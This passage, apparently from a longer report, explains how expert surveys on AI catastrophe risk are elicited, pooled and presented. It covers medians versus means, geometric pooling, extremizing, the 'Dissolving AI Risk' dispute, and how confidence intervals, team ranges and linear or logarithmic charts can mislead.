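This format separates two sources of disagreement. Suppose two forecasters accept the table's figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, that progress can only be slow or rapid. If the first thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 20% of 10% plus 80% of 2%, or 3.6%. If the second thinks it has an 80% chance, his is 8.4%. They agree about how dangerous AI is at each speed of progress but disagree about the speed, which they can check by waiting a few years. A survey that asked only for the overall probability would make them appear to disagree about the danger.

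In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They still disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective measures first.

A world with rapid AI progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways, such as how fiercely countries compete, and a policy of slowing AI down might leave those differences in place. We therefore can't conclude that such a policy would cut the risk to a fifth. The institute says only that the scenarios "partially" identify the added risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend making forecasts conditional on decisions, such as different investment or diplomatic strategies, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell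 whether a particular action would change that chance.

Estimates also depend heavily on which outcome is asked about. The same panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. So "experts expect an AI disaster by 2050" and "experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or less" are both defensible headlines about the same survey. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 5% from AI researchers in 2023, because that survey would count permanent disempowerment that killed few people, which is not a catastrophe under this survey's definition, and might not count the deaths of a billion people, which is.

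The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. But experts differed on what counted as "AI-related". Some thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others treated familiar dangers as separate from AI. Two experts could therefore expect the same war and disagree about whether it was AI-related.

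### Forecasts of other people's answers

To turn conditional forecasts into an overall probability, a reader needs to know how likely each future is. The panel's first report, published in 2025, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, but the experts had not given those probabilities.

A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, exposed the mistake in November 2025. It quotes the question, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The experts were forecasting how their colleagues would vote, but the report presented the expected share of votes as the probability of each outcome.

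In an election, a candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. People easily confuse the two numbers. In a Pew Research Center experiment, readers who saw a candidate's probability of winning were more confident about the result than readers who saw only a projected vote share.

An expert on the panel could be certain that progress would be moderate and still answer 23% for "rapid", because she expected 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid". Another expert might think that rapid progress has a 20% chance, that 90% of the panel would recognize it, and that 10% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't happen. On average, he should expect a share of 26% (20% of 90% plus 80% of 10%). His best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the institute penalizes the squared error, he should answer 26%, but if it penalizes the absolute error, he should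 answer 10%, the more likely of the two results. Nobody can infer from the published 23% how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, particularly as some of them probably misread the question.

The institute corrected the report after another forum user worked through the problem and discussed it with them. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute used the complicated wording because in 2030 it can count the votes and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". A second question asking for the probability of the rapid scenario would have given readers the figure they wanted.

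The same post argued that even the slow scenario was very ambitious, so the choice of scenarios might lead respondents to expect too much progress. This is a reasonable worry about any fixed set of options, but it looks weaker after AI's Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

### Rounding and zeros

Whole percentages are precise enough for someone whose estimate is 30%, but they erase most of the differences among people who think catastrophe is unlikely. The panel's median of 0.08% for slow progress by 2030 would have been 0% on a form that accepted only whole numbers.

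*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, shows how much disagreement such a form can hide. Of 163 forecasts for extinction caused by AI, seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. When the other forecasts are converted to a risk per year, the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the 5th.

Taken literally, a forecast of zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. The usual rule for updating a belief multiplies the odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Experienced forecasters know this, so most of the six superforecasters probably meant "too small to bother with". A questionnaire could separate people who reject the whole idea from people who consider it a remote risk by asking anyone who enters zero whether they mean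 impossible, less than one in a million or something else.

### Asking a group more than once

In all the surveys described here, people answered alone. Other methods let experts learn from each other before they give a final number. The best known is Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed during the Cold War. Experts give their estimates anonymously, and an organizer sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the interquartile range, often with the reasons behind unusual answers. The experts then revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity is meant to keep people from deferring to the most senior or most talkative member.

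The investigate-discuss-estimate-aggregate protocol, or IDEA, adds open discussion. Each expert first studies the question and makes a private estimate, typically with a lowest and a highest plausible value as well as a best guess. The group then compares the anonymous estimates and discusses why they differ, partly to check whether everyone has understood the question the same way. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organizer combines these mathematically, so the experts do not have to agree. The discussion could be especially useful for questions about AI catastrophe, since it would reveal when one expert counts disempowerment as a catastrophe and another does not.

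Both methods tend to bring estimates closer together, but such agreement can be worthless. For example, five experts might answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, learn that the median is 5%, and each move halfway toward it without hearing any arguments. Their new answers would be 2.5%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 32.5%. The median would stay the same, but the interquartile range would narrow from 1–15% to 3–10% and the mean would fall from 16.2% to 10.6%. A report on the second round alone would show much closer agreement, although the experts had learned nothing except the group's median.

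If the other experts are well informed, their opinions are evidence that a sensible person should take into account, so moving toward the group is not always mere conformity. But the organizer then no longer has five independent judgments, and may mistake one expert's opinion and four experts who adopted it for five who reached the same conclusion separately. One way to test for conformity is to give some panelists only the group's median and others only the arguments. If the median alone moves people just as far, the arguments probably account for little of the movement.

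Feedback does not always produce agreement of either kind. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters and experts stayed far apart on AI despite months of debate, although the reward for persuading others may have encouraged some to defend their positions instead of reconsidering them. The audience at the Harvard book talk did change its answers, but people could have been persuaded by a good argument or could have wanted to agree with the speaker. If organizers publish private estimates from before and after a discussion, along with each person's reasons for changing, readers can at least try to judge which explanation is right.

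## How many estimates become one number

Suppose a government asks five experts for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. An official who wants one figure for a briefing has to combine these answers, which statisticians call aggregation or pooling. The table shows the results of the simplest rules, and how they change if the most optimistic expert lowers her answer to one in a million and then to zero.

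| Rule | Calculation | Lowest answer 0.1% | Lowest answer 0.0001% | Lowest answer 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | Multiply the n answers and take the nth root | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Turn the answers into odds, multiply them, take the nth root and turn the result back into a probability | 6.1% | 1.6% | 0% |
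| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest answers and average the rest | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the n answers and divide by n | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% probability means odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The official could print any figure in the third column, from 3.9% to 23.2%, and defend it as the experts' average.

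### Medians and arithmetic means

The median describes the group and requires no assumption about who is right. It is also hard to manipulate, because it ignores how far the outer answers lie from the middle. But when a question has more than two outcomes, the medians may not add up to 100%. A forum essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The median for each outcome is 25%, so the medians add up to only 75%. A survey that reports separate medians for extinction, disempowerment and neither can have the same problem.

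The arithmetic mean, also called the linear pool, always gives probabilities that add up to 100%. It is the right rule if you believe that one of the experts has the correct probability but have no idea which. Each answer then has a one-in-five chance of being correct, and the overall chance of extinction is 23.2%. The drawback is that high answers dominate. The 90% alone contributes 18 of the 23.2 percentage points, while the optimist's move from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the mean by only 0.02 points, however good her reasons.

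A trimmed mean estimates what the bulk of the group thinks and protects the result against typing errors and people who aren't taking the question seriously. But somebody has to decide how much to trim. In a survey of a thousand people, dropping the top and bottom 2% may do little harm. With five experts, dropping the highest and lowest estimates removes the two opinions the official most needs to hear.

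### Geometric means

A geometric mean multiplies the answers, so it responds to the ratios between small probabilities, which barely affect an arithmetic mean. It suits someone who thinks an extreme answer probably reflects strong evidence and should count accordingly.

The geometric mean gives contradictory results when applied directly to probabilities, though, depending on whether the official asked about extinction or survival. The geometric mean of the five experts' probabilities of extinction is 3.9%. Their probabilities of no extinction are 99.9%, 99%, 95%, 80% and 10%, and the geometric mean of these is 59.6%, which implies a 40.4% chance of extinction. A contributor to the forum discussion *aggregating forecasts* says this happens because the geometric mean treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 unequally, and recommends the geometric mean of odds.

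The remedy is to rescale the two results to add up to 100%. Dividing 3.9% by the total of 63.5% gives 6.1%, which is exactly the geometric mean of odds. Statisticians also call this the logarithmic pool, because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. It treats an event and its opposite alike, but with three or more outcomes its results don't always add up to 100%. In the example with three experts, it gives each outcome 32.5%, about 97% in total.

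Under either geometric rule, a single answer of zero makes the result zero, even if the other four experts say 90%. A single answer of 100% makes the geometric mean of odds give 100%, and if one expert says 0% and another says 100%, that mean is undefined. This matters in practice because the seven zeros in the persuasion tournament would have made the geometric mean of all its AI extinction forecasts zero.

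Analysts usually replace the zeros with a small number, and their choice can matter more than any expert's opinion. If the optimist says 0% and the analyst changes it to 0.01%, the geometric mean of odds gives a group estimate of 4.0%. If the analyst changes it to 1%, the estimate is 9.4%. Had she answered 0.1%, the estimate would have been 6.1%, so with the 1% replacement her more optimistic answer raises the group's estimate.

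### Extremizing

All these rules give a result between the lowest and highest answers. That can be wrong when the experts hold different pieces of evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two people who both start at 50%, look at separate evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that favors "no" by 3 to 1. Together the evidence favors "no" by 9 to 1, so somebody who had seen all of it would say 10%, which is lower than either person's estimate.

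Extremizing is meant to correct for this by raising the combined odds to a power greater than one, which moves the result away from 50%. If the experts began at even odds and had no evidence in common, the right power would be the number of experts. For the five answers, that would give a probability of about one in 835,000. If the experts all had the same evidence, the right power would be one, which leaves the 6.1% unchanged. Real groups fall between these two cases. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, who study the mathematics of forecasting, calculated that a power of about 1.73 is the safest choice under certain assumptions. That power turns 6.1% into 0.9%, while a power of 2.5, which some forecasters have used, turns it into 0.1%.

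Extremizing depends on the starting point, the probability the experts would have given before they saw any evidence. If the two people in the example had started at 10% instead of 50%, their answers of 25% would mean that each had found evidence *for* the event, and the combined answer should be 50%. Extremizing should therefore move the result away from the starting point. If that was 1% for AI extinction, a power of 1.73 would raise the five experts' 6.1% to 20%. Nobody knows what the starting point for such an event should be, so someone could use the method to justify either 0.9% or 20% from the same answers.

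Extremizing has a fairly good record on ordinary questions. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues combined 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about world politics. The extremized geometric mean of odds was the most accurate rule they tried, and the geometric mean of odds beat the median and the arithmetic mean even without extremizing. A forecaster later compared the rules on 847 resolved questions from the prediction website Metaculus, using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. Extremizing with a power of 2.5 made little difference to the Brier score and worsened the results on another score.

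The best simple rule in that comparison, with a score of 0.114, was the geometric mean of probabilities, even though its results for "yes" and "no" can add up to less than 1. It probably did best because users of the site tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", and the rule's bias toward "no" offset that error. Nobody knows whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of AI catastrophe, so it is risky to choose a rule for those forecasts because it worked on elections and wars.

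### Weighting by performance

Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts estimate quantities from their own field that the analyst already knows or soon will, giving for each a median and a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. The analyst scores them on calibration, meaning how well the true values match the stated probabilities, and on information, meaning how narrow their ranges are.

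An expert's weight is the product of these two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The final estimate is the weighted arithmetic mean, which is the sum of each answer times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. Often only a few experts have any influence. If the expert who said 1% received three-quarters of the weight and the one who said 20% received the rest, the result would be 5.75%. With the weights swapped, it would be 15.25%.

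This rule gives more weight to people with proven skill, which is sensible if the test of skill resembles the real question. Engineers who estimate the life of one kind of valve can reasonably take a test on another. No such test exists for AI catastrophe, and in the persuasion tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. If skill on the test is unrelated to opinions about catastrophe, weighting a large group by skill will leave the mean roughly unchanged and only make it depend on fewer people.

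Dietrich and List (2014) warn in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that if weights vary from one event to another, the combined probabilities may no longer add up. This could happen if each expert gets more weight on her own specialty, even though that seems natural.

### Why no rule has every good property

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed the many rules that statisticians had proposed by then. Much of the theory starts from properties a good rule should have and works out which rules have them. Some of these properties are incompatible.

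Methods of combining estimates differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose a discovery convinces all five experts that the odds of extinction are ten times what they thought. The official can combine the experts' revised estimates, or she can revise the old combined figure herself. Ideally, both would give the same result, a property called external Bayesianity. The geometric mean of odds gives 39.5% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 43% if the experts revise first and 75% if the official averages first. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain conditions the logarithmic pool is the only rule with this property.

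Another is that the combined probability of an event should depend only on what people think about that event. Dietrich and List point out that this stops an organizer from manipulating the combined chance of snow by adding a question about hail. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that has this property and also adopts the experts' view whenever they all agree. As *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains, no formula can satisfy both the test about new evidence and the requirement that probabilities add up consistently. (Adopting one person's opinions and ignoring everyone else's would satisfy both, but that is hardly aggregation.)

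The conflict disappears if there is only one yes-or-no question. With an odd number of experts, even the median then passes the test about new evidence, because the discovery multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The conflict returns when the official divides "catastrophe" into extinction and disempowerment, which she often needs to do.

How much this matters is disputed. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports an objection from the statistician Dennis Lindley and from Genest and Zidek that a combined distribution isn't any individual's belief, so there is no reason to require it to behave like one. That is fair if the figure only summarizes a survey. But an official who intends to act on the figure and update it as news arrives is treating it as her own belief, so the inconsistencies matter to her. The field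 also hasn't settled on the best rule for combining estimates. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, prefer the linear pool because it preserves a consensus about what the evidence supports, which they say other rules don't.

The choice of pooling rule may also depend on how someone will score the forecast. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, connect each pooling rule to a scoring rule. The arithmetic mean corresponds to the Brier score, and the logarithmic pool corresponds to a score that penalizes confident errors much more heavily. The matching pooling rule guarantees the largest improvement over picking an expert at random, whatever the outcome.

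Experts who know the rule can try to exploit it. If the five answers go into an arithmetic mean, the person who believes 20% can lower the result from 23.2% to exactly 20% by claiming to believe 3.9%. The geometric mean of odds is more vulnerable to very low answers. The person who believes 1% can lower the result from 6.1% to 1% by answering one in 1.1 million, whereas she could lower the arithmetic mean by at most 0.2 points. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that any rule that passes the test about new evidence and meets a few other basic conditions, such as treating all experts equally, is open to manipulation under the paper's definition. Small panels on AI risk therefore call for caution, because participants often care a great deal about the published number.

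### When combining makes sense

You can't tell which rule to use from the numbers alone. A reader's comment under *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is 1%, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying, and the sensible response is to ignore the tenth person. A reply applies the same numbers to a different question, whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people have guessed from the length of the sequence. The tenth has looked it up in a database and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, so it makes sense to ignore the other nine.

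Dietrich and List base the choice of pooling method on what the combined figure is for and what the experts know. If the figure is meant to represent the members of a group fairly, they consider linear pooling justifiable. If it is meant to reflect the evidence, they recommend geometric pooling when everyone has the same information, and multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them when each person has private information. AI researchers who answer a survey have both shared information, from reading many of the same papers, and private information, from their own work, in unknown proportions.

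Combining estimates works best when people hold different pieces of evidence about one question. Two engineers who have inspected different parts of a bridge each know something the other doesn't, so a good rule uses both reports. It is less clear what a combined figure means when people hold rival models of the world, because the figure falls between their views without resting on any measurement. An expert who says 0.1% may think intelligence gives a machine little power over people, while one who says 90% may think any machine much smarter than us would take control.

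An arithmetic mean can still represent a reader's doubt about which model is right, but then the weights are the reader's own judgment. Equal weighting is only one choice, and its result depends on which experts are invited. If the official invites a colleague who shares the 90% expert's model, the arithmetic mean rises from 23% to 34% and the median from 5% to 12.5%, without any new evidence about AI.

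A geometric mean can be dangerous when estimates are very far apart. If one surveyor says a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in a billion, the geometric mean of the odds is about one in 32,000. That makes the house look safe, but anyone who thinks the first surveyor might be right has good reason to leave. Some climate researchers, who also work with rival models, argue against combining those models at all.

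It helps to know more than each expert's final number. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two political scientists whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes the extraterrestrial idea seriously, the man should probably disregard that person's opinion about the state too. He would not have known to do so if he had asked only about the state. An AI survey that collects only percentages misses this kind of evidence about its experts.

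### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), a health economist's entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, shows how much can depend on these choices. The Future Fund, a charitable fund, put the chance of catastrophe at 15% once artificial general intelligence existed. The essay puts the risk of a catastrophe due to out-of-control AI at about 1.6%.

The essay uses a survey of 42 readers of online forums where people often discuss AI risk. They gave probabilities for six steps that would all have to happen, such as AI systems gaining the opportunity to do great damage and then becoming powerful enough to disempower humanity permanently. The author picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. One very low answer makes the product tiny, and no high answer can compensate, because even multiplying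 by 100% changes nothing. Just over half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or more. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. The author concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

A critic who worked for the foundation behind the contest, but had no part in judging it, replied that the arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%, and that this was the figure to bet on. Suppose you win a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, someone who believes 25% will accept the bet and someone who believes 9% will refuse it. Over many such bets, with a new unknown coin each time, the person who accepts will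 gain an average of $5 per bet.

The author answered that forecasters have good reasons to prefer the geometric mean of odds when they pool opinions, but that he held this preference only weakly and thought the shape of the distribution mattered more than any average. He gave the example of a shop that sells no trousers because it stocks them only for the average number of human legs, about 1.97. He also compared AI risk to a house whose wiring is either safe or terrible, depending on who installed it. The owner gains more by finding out who did the work than by calculating an average risk of fire.

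The advice about the house is good, but it doesn't justify the 1.6%. According to the essay's results, 7.6% of the simulated worlds have a risk above 35%. If these are the chances of living in different worlds, the dangerous ones alone contribute at least 7.6% of 35%, or 2.7%, which is more than the essay's total. Someone could instead treat the 5,000 results as opinions and pool them with a geometric mean, which is the interpretation the headline figure requires. But then the fact that half of them are below 3% doesn't show how likely we are to live in a low-risk world, so the essay's conclusion doesn't follow.

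The critic's 9.65% is the right average of the simulated results, but the simulation is flawed because it combines different people's answers. Another reader imagined one person who gives every step a 10% probability and another who gives every step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. Picking each step's answer from either person at random gives an average of only 2.6%, because this creates many imaginary experts who are pessimistic about some steps and optimistic about others, though no real respondent thinks that way.

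The author checked the effect of mixing different people's answers by multiplying each respondent's own six answers instead. The arithmetic mean rose from 9.65% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Mixing answers had therefore nearly halved the arithmetic mean, but the choice of average changed the result more, by a factor of at least six. The geometric mean also depended heavily on a few low answers. It rose to about 7% when the author removed extreme answers, including the lowest tenth.

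The survey had also asked directly for the overall probability. Combined by the author's preferred rule, the geometric mean of odds, the answers came to 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from the respondents' own steps. (The match with the five experts' arithmetic mean is a coincidence.) Either people underestimate how quickly six probabilities shrink when multiplied, as the author believes, or the six steps leave out routes to catastrophe that respondents had in mind when they gave an overall figure. The data don't show which explanation is right. The essay calls 1.6% the community's best guess, which is misleading because, as the author acknowledged, almost every respondent had put the overall risk higher.

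## What a reported range can mean

Many reports give a range instead of a single average. A range looks more candid, but people write very different things in the same form, "X to Y%". All five of these are real:

| Range | What lies between the ends | Effect of asking more people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10–0.75% | Plausible values for superforecasters' median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 | Narrows |
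| 0.0001–37% | The middle 90% of individual estimates of the same risk, from superforecasters and experts together | Stays about as wide |
| 5–10% | AI researchers' medians for extinction or similar disempowerment, under different wordings | The wordings still give different medians |
| 35–65% | Several forecasters' estimates that AI will surpass top experts before 2028 | Stays the same or widens |
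| 10–25% | One person's estimate of a civilization-scale catastrophe | None |

### Intervals for a median

The median answer from the 88 superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament was 0.38%, for which Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. The interval comes from bootstrapping, in which a computer picks 88 answers at random from the original 88, putting each one back before the next pick, so some answers turn up more than once and others not at all. The computer records the median of the picked answers and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of those medians. It estimates how far 0.38% may be from the median of all superforecasters, if those who took part were typical.

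With 88 people, such an interval usually runs from about the 35th-lowest answer to about the 54th. So only about twenty of the superforecasters gave answers inside it, with about 34 below and 34 above. If 8,800 people had disagreed in the same proportions, the interval would have contained only about 2% of their answers.

The individual answers were much further apart. Without the seven answers of exactly zero, the 5th percentile for superforecasters and experts together was about 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the 95th was 37%. The top of that range is about 400,000 times the bottom, compared with 7.5 times for the confidence interval. Including the zeros would lower the 5th percentile further.

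A confidence interval can be wide because the group is small, so a wide one isn't a sign of disagreement either. For the tournament's 15 experts on existential risk in general, the interval was 1.9% to 14%. Its top was 7.4 times its bottom, almost the same ratio as for the superforecasters. But the experts' highest estimate was only about 100 times their lowest, while the superforecasters' highest was about 100 billion times their lowest above zero. The experts' median was just as uncertain, despite their much closer agreement, because there were so few of them.

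Intervals for a mean also shrink as more people answer. Their width depends on the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. The main extinction question in the 2023 survey had 1,321 respondents and a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, so the standard error was 0.6 points. In 2022 only 149 people answered that question, and the same standard deviation would have given a standard error of 1.9 points. Nine times as many people make the interval a third as wide, even if they disagree just as much.

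Grace and colleagues printed a warning about this under their chart of arrival dates, but their chart of extinction estimates has no such warning. The bars on the extinction chart show one standard error, which for the 2023 mean of 16.2% would run from 15.6% to 16.8%. A 95% interval would run from about 15.0% to 17.4%. Neither range shows that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

### Different wordings and assumptions

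Grace and colleagues report "medians of 5% or 10%" for three versions of the extinction question, each answered by a different group. Written as "5% to 10%", the medians would look like a margin of error, but surveying many more researchers would not necessarily bring them closer together. If AI Impacts had asked only one version, there would have been no range, but the researchers would have disagreed just as much.

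The paper's abstract also reports that 38% to 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. A hurried reader could mistake this range for the probability of extinction.

The effects of chance and method are easiest to tell apart when someone publishes both for the same number. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the test scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. The result also depends on how one estimates the difficulty of the test questions, so METR repeated the calculation under other assumptions and got figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

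Someone who saw only the confidence interval would conclude that progress had sped up by at least half, but under one set of assumptions it had barely sped up. A confidence interval allows for chance in the data but assumes that the method is right. METR also gave a broader judgment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

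### Ranges from a team and from one person

Lifland and colleagues write for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They forecast "a 35-65% chance" that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This range is a forecast of AI capabilities, not a p(doom).

The post has six authors, and the group usually gives its members' forecasts separately. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, records that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. So the natural reading of "35–65%" is that the lowest estimate among the six was 35% and the highest was 65%. The range could also be a single vague estimate that all six share. Only on the first reading is there a disagreement to explain, since one author would then think the event almost twice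 as likely as another does.

A range that runs from the lowest estimate to the highest can't narrow when another person joins, and a single outsider may widen it a lot. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. They disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. This milestone differs slightly from the team's, but Erdil allowed an extra year and was still well below 35%. Neither man considered this a huge difference, because both thought either probability called for a serious plan.

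A team's range also doesn't protect against errors that its members share. Less than three months before the November forecast, even the group's boldest model-based forecast gave a less than 4% chance to the amount of AI-driven acceleration that METR's estimates then implied.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in a 2023 interview that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization might be between 10% and 25%. Since only one person is speaking, the range can't show disagreement. Perhaps he hadn't settled on a number, or he may have thought the risk was 10% if governments and companies acted sensibly and 25% if they didn't, which would make the range a pair of conditional forecasts. Some probability theorists would treat the ends as betting prices. Someone with this range would pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens,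 but would not sell the ticket for less than $25.

A personal range is easier to test when it is about a quantity, such as a date or a number of tonnes, because the true value will fall inside or outside it. A range of 10% to 25% for the probability of a catastrophe is harder to test, because the catastrophe will either happen or not, and neither outcome shows whether the probability was within the range. An official who has to compare the risk with the cost of reducing it must choose a number within the range, or check that the decision would be the same at both ends.

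### Two camps

Even a range that measures spread can hide how people divide. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed mainly foreign policy experts between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI (the most advanced AI of the day) would be by 2035. Respondents moved a slider between "highly concentrated", with two or three actors able to build it, and "widely distributed", with dozens.

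The results appear in two articles. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that 46% of respondents expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion. Only 10% gave a score between 40 and 60 on the scale of 0 to 100, compared with the roughly 20% that would have done so if the answers had been spread evenly.

An interquartile range would not reveal such a gap. If half of a group answers 25 and the other half answers 75, the mean is 50 and the interquartile range is 25 to 75. A group whose answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100 has the same mean and interquartile range. A reader who saw only those figures would probably picture most people near 50, where the first group has nobody. The split of 46% to 54% isn't enough on its own to show a gap either, because it could also come from people who all answered between 45 and 55.

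An average summarizes the answers to another of the survey's questions much better. Asked how coherent international AI governance would be by 2035, more than 80% of respondents gave scores below 50. The answers clustered around the mean of 32 and the median of 29.

Brandt and Segal offer two explanations for the split over who will build frontier AI. Respondents may disagree about whether progress will keep requiring ever larger models and more computing power, which only a few actors can afford. Or they may understand "diffusion" differently. The instructions were to think of the frontier as a moving target, but someone who forgot this and imagined dozens of countries building AI as good as today's best would have chosen the "widely distributed" end. Their shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, gives only the first explanation and calls the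 experts "genuinely" split. They may be, but the survey can't rule out that they understood the term differently.

The majority also depended on who replied. Of the 95 respondents known to be 65 or older, only 32% expected concentration, compared with 61% of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49 and 53% of the 64 aged 50 to 64. In the two younger groups combined, about 57% expected concentration, so leaving out the oldest group would have reversed the headline. The two camps also may not have been sure of their answers. The questionnaire measured confidence separately, and Brandt and Segal describe the respondents as humble about their predictions.

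### Linear and logarithmic charts

A chart of every answer would show the two camps, but for small probabilities the scale also matters. On a linear chart, equal distances represent equal numbers of percentage points. If the chart is ten centimeters tall and runs from 0% to 100%, an estimate of 0.38% is less than half a millimeter from the bottom. Half the superforecasters' answers are at or below that height, so they look like a single clump at zero, although the highest of them is over a hundred million times the lowest nonzero answer.

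On a logarithmic chart, equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 0.001% to 0.01% is as tall as the step from 1% to 10%, so the clump separates into distinct answers. The choice of scale can even reverse the apparent trend, as the tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI show:

| Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
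| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |

As the deadline gets later, the groups move apart on a linear chart but closer together on a logarithmic one, and both charts are correct. Percentage points matter more to someone counting lives, because the expected number of deaths is the probability times the population. With eight billion people, the gap is about 1.6 million expected deaths for 2030 and about 210 million for 2100. Ratios matter more to someone asking how much evidence would change a group's mind, because new evidence multiplies the odds. Superforecasters would need evidence favoring extinction by about 200 to 1 to reach the AI experts' estimate for 2030, but only about 8 to 1 for 2100.

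Logarithmic charts have their own faults. They cannot show zero, so whoever draws one must omit zeros or move them to an arbitrary tiny value. They put a wide gap between one in a billion and one in a trillion, though few forecasters could explain choosing one over the other. They also compress the top of the scale, so estimates of 90% and 99.9% appear almost level, although the odds differ more than a hundredfold. A logarithmic scale of odds would separate them, but most readers would find it harder to understand, and it cannot show 0% or 100%.

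## How climate assessments report disagreement

Readers of an AI survey have to work out for themselves what a range means. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has written rules that give its authors one set of words for when an outcome is improbable and another for when the evidence is thin or conflicting. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a recent workshop explains that these authors draw on published studies, and that 195 governments then approve the summary of each report line by line. Other climate researchers avoid collective statements and print each expert's judgment separately.

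### Confidence and likelihood

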